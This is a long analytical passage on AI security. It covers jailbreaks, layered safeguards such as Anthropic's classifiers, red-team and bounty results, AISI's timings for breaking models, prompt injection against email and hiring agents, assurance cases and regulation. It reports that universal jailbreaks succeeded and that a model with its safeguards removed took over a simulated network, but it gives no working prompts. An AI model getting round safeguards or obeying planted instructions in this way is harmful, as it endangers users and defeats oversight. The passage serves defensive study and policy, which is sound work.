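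A jailbroken agent can take actions as well as write text, but this gives the developer few additional ways to control it. A user who wants to attack a company's network can run the agent's tools on their own computer, where the developer cannot install a monitor. The developer then sees only the text going into and out of the model.

Such a user could gain a lot, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in for attackers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the network had no human defenders.

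In a draft guide, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) calls guardrails "modestly effective" for company-hosted models. He considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can also turn to open models, and recommends working to reduce the harm that misuse causes.

### Designs that avoid judging meaning

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, since a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective and selective for protein models with public weights, though further training might undo it. The method suits subjects where the danger comes from specialised facts, but it would probably do less to prevent hacking. In the network test, the models worked out new techniques from their knowledge of operating systems,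 network protocols and cryptography, much of which a good programming assistant also needs.

A developer can also restrict who may use a model. Ordinary software can check whether an account is on an approved list, without judging what the user writes. But someone has to decide whom to trust, and criminals can steal an approved user's password. Restricting access to a specialised tool achieves little if outsiders can rebuild it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the nonprofit SecureBio of whether AI agents can reproduce biological AI models from published papers. On six tasks, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained not to refuse reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

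Developers can give the strongest guarantee by limiting a product's possible outputs. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' messages, and its software accepts only the names of five departments as answers. No prompt can make this product explain how to build a bomb. The help service with prewritten answers, the earlier counterexample to Vassilev's theorem, is safe for the same reason. In both cases, a program can check each output against a short list that the developer has permitted.

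Design can therefore stop jailbreaks in some products. Doing so is much harder for a general-purpose assistant that anyone can use, because people want to discuss almost any subject with it in their own words.

### Several imperfect layers

Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

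Developers usually combine several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers that check the user's request and the model's answer. They also monitor accounts for signs of abuse, so that staff can investigate or ban users. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer tries to block it quickly, for example by retraining a classifier.

Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. If an attack has a one in ten chance of getting past each of two layers, and the failures are independent, it has a one in a hundred chance of getting past both. But the model and its classifiers were all trained on examples, and an unusual wording that gets past one may get past the others. An attacker can also search for a prompt that gets past every layer. Account monitoring is harder to evade with clever wording, because it can count how often a user triggers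 a classifier. But it misses attacks that the classifiers miss, and a banned user may be able to open another account.

Sharma and colleagues tested layered safeguards on a sample of attack prompts from their own red-teaming. With refusal training alone, about 14 percent of the prompts produced a harmful answer. Adding a classifier that checks requests reduced this to 2 percent, and adding a second one that checks answers reduced it to 0.5 percent.

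Refusal training has also improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results for its classifiers, including their failures. The team begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes example requests and answers of each kind, and the team varies these by translating, rephrasing and adding known jailbreaks.

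The team then trains two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's request. The other estimates, after each token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the software cuts the answer off.

A developer can adapt this system to a new threat by changing the constitution and retraining the classifiers. But nobody can prove how a classifier will label a prompt unlike its training examples, so Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype.

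Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them actively participated over two months. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden requests in a subject. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

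Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable help with many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 percent. This is a good argument about novices, but an expert stuck on one step needs only one answer.

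The team traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to an ordinary programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Developers can fix such an error completely, so conventional engineering and testing are useful even for a safeguard that depends on judging meaning.

The trial's most serious limitation was that the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more practical version. When it guarded only against chemical weapons, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 percent. With the wider set of rules from the trial, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the practical version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. But human attackers had spent their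 thousands of hours testing the prototype, not this version.

### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on it. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

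The public's success is compatible with the invited experts' failure. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they still have about a 28 percent chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The systems and questions may also have differed in difficulty.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader showed participants whether the answers they got were detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions in them to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers after a jailbreak. The challenge therefore measured how long the classifiers resisted jailbreaks, but not how well quick fixes work.

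### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's next version uses less compute and is harder to bypass. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original design judged each answer separately from the request, and some harmful answers look innocent when read alone. The new version replaces the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and answer together.

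This increased the compute required by half, so the team added a lighter check to select the exchanges that need a closer look. In the final version, this check is a linear probe of the kind Schulz recommended, which takes almost no compute to run. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. Because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, the combination is stronger than either alone.

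Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost, original = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
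| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. The original design had yielded four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours each.

The savings in computing are clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker. With one flaw in 198,000 attempts, the upper bound of 4.7/n is about 2.4 flaws per 100,000 attempts. That is higher than the 1.9 per 100,000 that the team found in the original design, so the final version could be no better, although finding only one flaw makes an improvement more likely than not. Treating the attempts as independent also makes the bound look more precise than it is.

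Test results for the two-stage version depended on who was attacking it. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The low refusal rates also depend on the subject. Few ordinary users ask about nerve agents, whereas programmers ask about security flaws every day. Claude Fable 5's filters, which also covered cybersecurity, intervened far more often.

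### How long experts need to break a model

AISI has tested safeguards from several companies and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and over 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

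The improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025). AISI found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to attack. AISI thinks the developer's investment in safeguards mattered more.

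In 2026 AISI continued to break the models it tested:

- Its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.
- In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.
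- AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some within hours, according to an account of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, whereas earlier attacks often made a model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two earlier attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other.

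In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI measured, in dollars, the cost of attacking four leading models for their *AI Security Leaderboard*. They combined publicly known techniques at random and counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one dangerous subject. Finding a universal combination cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the cost for those two as $14,000 or more.

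GPT-5.6 Sol passed this static test only weeks after AISI's experts had repeatedly jailbroken GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had blocked the attacks they reported. The test also left many combinations untried. By the rule of three, 1,000 failed combinations are consistent with 300,000 working ones among the more than 100 million possible.

### What the rising hours could mean

The growth from 10 minutes to 7 hours may reflect real progress in making attacks harder. AISI broke the earlier model with a publicly known technique, whereas its expert had to invent a new one for the later model. A novice could have copied the first attack but would probably need far longer than 7 hours to develop the second. AISI's experts can also have help that criminals lack. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to its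 safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some of its enforcement.

On a more sceptical view, the hours measure only how well a model resists the techniques that experts have at the time. The 40-fold increase partly compares the time needed to copy an attack with the time needed to invent one. If the inventor publishes the new attack, the next person may again need only minutes to jailbreak the model, until the developer blocks the attack. Expert hours also leave out automated work. The Star describes AISI's team using a program that sent thousands of prompts to one model.

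In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues' paper reported Anthropic's strongest results, AISI announced a new automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The expert review of HAWK lost much of its value in a similar way later that year.

There is good evidence of progress against novices and published attacks, which well-defended models now often resist. The evidence is weaker for skilled attackers. AISI's experts needed 5 to 7 hours to get past the safeguards in the best-defended cases in 2025, and about 6 hours in the case reported in May 2026. These tests covered different models and subjects, so they can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the time is still rising quickly.

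### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could attack old and new models with the same new technique. If a technique invented in 2027 broke both of the models in AISI's comparison within 10 minutes, the later model's 7 hours would have reflected only its resistance to older techniques. If the later model still took many times as long to break as the earlier one, its safeguards would have protected it against an attack that its developer had not foreseen, which would be much better evidence of progress.

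It would also help to measure how long experts take to get past a fix after a developer blocks an attack. If they can do it in minutes with small changes, the developer has blocked one prompt or a few. If they need many hours again, the fix probably covers a whole family of attacks. Testers could repeat this over several rounds and publish the time, computing costs and inside help needed in each. They would need several independent teams, because a single team's time depends heavily on its skill and luck.

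Developers could provide evidence from real use by recording how long each jailbreak works before they block it. A jailbreak that takes 7 hours to find and works for only an afternoon takes a lot of effort for little use, but if it works for a month and a thousand people share it, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person.

Any comparison also needs a common definition of a successful jailbreak, since one that yields a single vague answer matters less than one that supports a long hacking operation. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released its first framework for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

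A safeguard can be useful even if attackers eventually defeat it. AISI argues that delaying misuse gives defenders time to prepare, for example by repairing software before criminals can use a powerful model to attack it. In 2026 it found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once an equally capable open model is available, criminals can cheaply remove its safeguards and no longer need to jailbreak the closed one. On those figures, a closed model's cybersecurity safeguards can delay misuse for about half a year. This assumes that no other company offers an equally capable model that someone can jailbreak for $58.

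## What evidence should support a claim that an AI system is secure

A developer who has tested or redesigned a system still has to persuade others that it is secure. Customers and regulators usually did not see the work, so they depend on what the developer publishes about it.

### What early red-team reports left out

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed public accounts of six red-teaming exercises. Five tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was the 2023 competition at DEF CON.

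Some teams had a narrow target, such as risks to national security, but more looked for harmful behaviour in general. A broad brief did not always produce the variety of attacks developers hoped for, because some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where bad answers were easy to get. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, so subjects that needed more effort may have gone untested.

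Only three of the six accounts gave specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one came with a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all. None fully reported the time and money spent. Feffer and colleagues accept that publishing examples can help attackers but see little risk in publishing what a team spent. Without that information, a reader can't judge how strongly a failed attack supports a claim that the system is secure.

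All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers described ways to reduce the harm, but often in too little detail for outsiders to judge whether these measures had worked. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may have conflicting interests when deciding whether to recommend blocking a release, while an external team usually has no power to block one. They warn that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval, with a company announcing that it tested a model but not what it found or fixed.

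The team also surveyed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that people would reject in any context, such as leaking private data. A claim that a model is "safe" therefore means little until the developer says which harms the claim covers.

The review relied on public documents, so the companies may have done more in private. It also found, in red-teaming's favour, that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Some developers now publish much more, such as the attack counts and model comparisons in Anthropic's 2026 system card. But Feffer and colleagues want teams to decide before a test how much risk is acceptable, and that is still a good question to ask of any report, because a developer who decides afterwards can call almost any result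 good enough.

### Testing more than the model

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most AI red-teaming starts too late, after the developer has built the model, and wrongly examines only the model. It proposes that red teams challenge the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the task needs AI and what the system must never do. During design, it would ask how components might interact and who could tamper with the data passing between them. Once the system is in use, it would check whether false alarms have led staff to ignore real ones.

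Someone could see from a diagram of Alice's email agent that one model both reads strangers' messages and can send data out, without anyone having to write an attack or even build the agent. However, Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework but no trial showing that it finds more flaws. They also acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not fully carry over to AI.

The organisers of DEF CON made a similar complaint more bluntly. In their first *Hackers' Almanack*, released in early February 2025, they titled the chapter on AI "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). The chapter draws on the 2024 competition, in which 48 of nearly 500 participants earned a total of $7,850 in bounties.

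Sven Cattell, who leads the group that ran the competition, writes in the chapter that the public cannot properly red-team a model when its documentation includes so little about what it is supposed to do. He expects language models always to have exploitable flaws and wants each break to be "expensive and short lived", much like Vassilev's aim of raising attackers' costs. He proposes a permanent system for reporting flaws, like those for ordinary software. Reports would need statistical evidence that a flaw is too easy to exploit, and people could report faults in benchmarks as well as in models.

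The chapter's closing policy recommendations put more weight on design because "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". They call for developers to define what a system should and should not do, then design and test it accordingly. That is practical advice for an email agent, but the chapter does not explain what a secure design would look like for a chatbot that anyone can talk to about anything.

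### CISA's view of red-teaming

*AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, places red-teaming within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems, which it treats as part of the same process for software in general. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. For Alice's agent, this would include checking that the monitor stops every forbidden call. Validation checks whether the system is fit for its purpose, which would include asking whether an agent that a stranger can mislead should summarise contracts at all.

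Spring and Bawa reject the idea that AI is too different for this process. Software caused fatal accidents long before language models existed. In 1986, a flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Its operations sometimes ran in the wrong order, which is hard to reproduce in a test. Ordinary software can also behave very differently after a tiny change in its input. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes.

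These examples show that AI is not unique in being dangerous or unpredictable, but they are weaker evidence that the existing process will give enough assurance. NGINX's developers could patch their flaw, but nobody has a comparable fix for a model that follows planted instructions. Spring and Bawa accept that the technical details differ, and mainly argue that companies should use the experience they already have instead of setting up a separate process for AI.

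### Why benchmarks are not a security meter

McGraw's institute, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), goes further and argues that no existing tool measures AI security. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares the field today, when people talk mainly about red-teaming and prompt injection, with software security in 1998, when they talked mainly about penetration testing and one kind of memory flaw. In BIML's announcement (2026), McGraw calls penetration testing a "badness-ometer" whose best possible reading is "who knows?", meaning that a system can pass the test and still be insecure.

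McGraw thinks benchmarks are even worse. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and a good score may show only that the model does well on that test. Katie McMahon, another member of the team, adds that a model can be good at security tasks without being secure. For example, a model that finds flaws in other people's code may still follow instructions in a malicious email.

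BIML cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents gave near-perfect scores to programs that had not completed a single task. Those benchmarks measure how well agents do jobs, so the result is only indirect evidence about security tests. Nasr and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that the standard attack in AgentDojo never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence.

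*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes a more hopeful view and treats the measurement itself as something that needs assurance. Its experiments are repeatable, its scoring rules are explicit, and its developers checked the automated judge against human ratings. They also want clear rules for changing the selection of attacks and models over time.

Some attack results are easier to interpret alongside the share of unsafe answers a model gives without an attack. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 10 percent of requests under attack. If the rates without an attack are 1 percent for the first model and 8 percent for the second, jailbreaks add nine percentage points for the first and two for the second. The second model's main problem is that it often gives unsafe answers even without an attack.

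A benchmark of this kind can reliably show that one version of a model resists a set of attacks better than another. BIML accepts benchmarks for comparing models on specific tasks. But more careful scoring would not let a developer predict what will happen when someone designs a new attack.

### Judging developers by how they work

BIML recommends finding out which development practices reliably reduce risk and applying them. Its example is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a survey of how organisations try to make their software secure. The survey began in 2006 with nine firms, according to its former owner, Synopsys. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* covers 111 organisations.

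Researchers interview people who work on software security and record what their organisation does. The latest edition lists 128 activities, Black Duck reports. They fall into four areas:

- **Governance** covers how the organisation manages and measures its security work.
- **Intelligence** covers shared knowledge, including threat models.
- **Touchpoints** cover checks during development, such as analysing a design or reviewing code.
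- **Deployment** covers how the organisation configures and maintains software in use.

An organisation can then compare itself with others. The survey describes what organisations do, and does not claim that they ought to do it.

BIML thinks a similar approach will "probably" work for AI. An earlier proposal, *MLSMM* (2023), sketched three levels of maturity for security practices at each stage of developing a machine-learning system. McGraw is one of BSIMM's creators, as *The current state of security* (2024) notes, so he is recommending an approach he helped to invent.

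BIML also wants developers to clean up training data and researchers to study how models work internally. Removing dangerous material from the data can help against jailbreaks. It is less likely to solve prompt injection, because a model trained on clean data still receives instructions and emails in one sequence of text.

The main objection to judging security by an organisation's practices is that a careful organisation can still produce an insecure product. A company could train all its staff and review every line of code, then release an email agent that reads strangers' messages and can send files anywhere. BSIMM would record the training and the reviews, but not the flaws in the product.

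### Do good practices reduce flaws?

Researchers have looked for an answer in open-source software, where the practices and many of the flaws are public. The OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool, gives a project up to ten points for each of 18 practices, such as having a second person review new code, and combines these into an overall score.

The first study, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022), found that packages with higher scores for security practices had more reported vulnerabilities. Its models explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation between packages.

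Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, identified several problems with that study. It covered only 2,422 packages and did not control for their age, size or popularity. It also compared each package's current practices with every vulnerability in its history, so a package could look bad because of flaws its developers had fixed years before.

The new study covered 146,951 projects from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. It counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in packages a project relied on. Zahan and Williams matched high-scoring projects with similar low-scoring ones and found that the high-scoring projects had fewer open vulnerabilities.

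This is encouraging for BIML, but part of the link with the overall score may be built in, because one of the 18 items in the Scorecard is whether a project has unfixed vulnerabilities. The results for individual practices avoid this problem. Active maintenance and restrictions on who can change the main code were both associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but so was having a licence file, which cannot remove a security flaw. Well-run projects probably tend to have licences, good security practices and fewer known flaws, so it is hard to tell how much the practices themselves reduce vulnerabilities.

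Code review was associated with more vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. The matched comparison also suggested that high-scoring projects took longer to replace vulnerable components. No study of this kind can count unreported flaws.

There appears to be no comparable study of AI developers. Even in ordinary software, *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on building security into rapid software development, found few security measures that anyone had validated with data. Good practices therefore justify somewhat more trust in a developer, but they are not enough to support a specific claim about a product.

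### Putting the argument in writing

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured and auditable set of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system correctly meets requirements such as safety or security. The developer starts with a specific main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can examine, such as a test result, a proof or a piece of code. The case also states its assumptions.

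A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail even if the evidence for it is correct. For Copilot's list of approved image addresses, the defeater was that one service on the list would forward requests to other sites.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that tests alone cannot provide systematic assurance for agents in safety-critical work, because nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail before it goes into use. This position paper is mainly about accidents, but the same reasoning applies to attackers, who look for failures that developers did not anticipate.

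An assurance case can be persuasive but wrong, particularly when its author wants to sell the system, so it needs a sceptical reviewer. *LLMs as Judges* reports that people still do most of this reviewing by hand. It describes an attempt to use language models to help, and recommends keeping a human involved.

### An assurance case for Alice's email agent

The developer of Alice's agent first needs a precise claim. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, distinguish four properties:

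- **Task alignment:** the agent pursues only goals that someone has authorised.
- **Action alignment:** each action serves those goals.
- **Source authorization:** the agent takes commands only from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation:** information goes only where its privileges allow.

Labels and a monitor work best for the last two. Deciding whether an action serves Alice's goals often requires judging what she meant.

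Suppose the developer claims that no email can make the agent send Alice's private data to anyone she has not approved. This is a claim about data isolation, and it covers every possible email. The argument might go as follows:

| Step | Main evidence | What tests can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers can send any email, but cannot change Alice's requests or the monitor. | A threat model, with reasons | Show that the assumption is false, for example by getting Alice to paste in a stranger's text |
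| 2. Every tool call and every email the agent reads goes through the monitor. | The system's architecture and code | Look for a way around the monitor |
| 3. Whatever the model writes, the monitor stops private data from reaching an unapproved recipient. | A proof about the design | Find a counterexample, but not rule one out |
| 4. The data labels and the list of approved recipients are correct. | Inspection of each data source and recipient | Check them one at a time |
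| 5. The software in use matches the design. | Tests with a program that always obeys the attacker, plus code review | Provide much of the evidence |
| 6. Staff will notice if one of these steps fails. | Logs, alerts and a response plan | Stage an attack and see whether anyone reacts |

Only design can support step 3, because no set of test emails can cover every possible email. Step 2 depends mainly on design, though testers may find a route that the designer overlooked. Tests are most useful for step 5, but they can also expose mistakes in the other steps, such as a wrong label in step 4.

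Alice would also want to know how often an email can make the agent give her a misleading summary. The monitor does not prevent this, so the developer needs a separate claim, supported by adaptive tests. The developer should also make a claim about the agent's usefulness, which it can test on a random sample of Alice's ordinary tasks.

Writing the case down also shows what to check again after a change. If the developer switches to a new language model, the proof in step 3 still holds because it doesn't depend on how well the model behaves, but the tests of misleading summaries need to be repeated. If the developer adds a tool for sharing files, the old summary results may still be useful, but steps 2, 3 and 4 need to be checked again.

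The argument is easier to make for an agent with a narrow job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers design choices suited to each of ten applications. An agent that only sorts email into folders, for instance, does not need permission to send anything. The argument is harder to make for a general chatbot, because no known rule could serve as step 3 for a claim like "No prompt will produce instructions for making a nerve agent". A more realistic claim would state how much time and skill a jailbreak takes, and how quickly the developer can block it.

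### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test those models adversarially and protect them against cyberattack. The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter have to write a framework for managing severe risks, evaluate their models and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. They also have to send regulators a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. This report is close to an assurance case. The companies also need safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, but they can choose how to design them.

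The American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

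None of these four sets of rules prescribes a secure design, such as a monitor for agents or a separation between instructions and data. They also focus on very large harms. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition would easily cover a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, but not an email that steals one customer's account number.

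Some rules for particular products address design. The *Hackers' Almanack* cites 48 pages of US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical device cybersecurity, which emphasise secure architecture and threat modelling. Guidance is weaker than a legal duty, though. Cattell says the underlying law requires vague "best efforts" before release, alongside detailed requirements for reporting vulnerabilities.

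The AI Act requires developers to make systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score job applicants, appropriately secure and resistant to outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. The EU has postponed this requirement for hiring systems until December 2027. It will then cover attacks like the one David C described, in which a candidate hides an instruction in a CV. A monitor can't prevent that attack, so the developer will have to rely on adaptive tests or design the hiring process so that a person reads the CV before anyone acts on the score.
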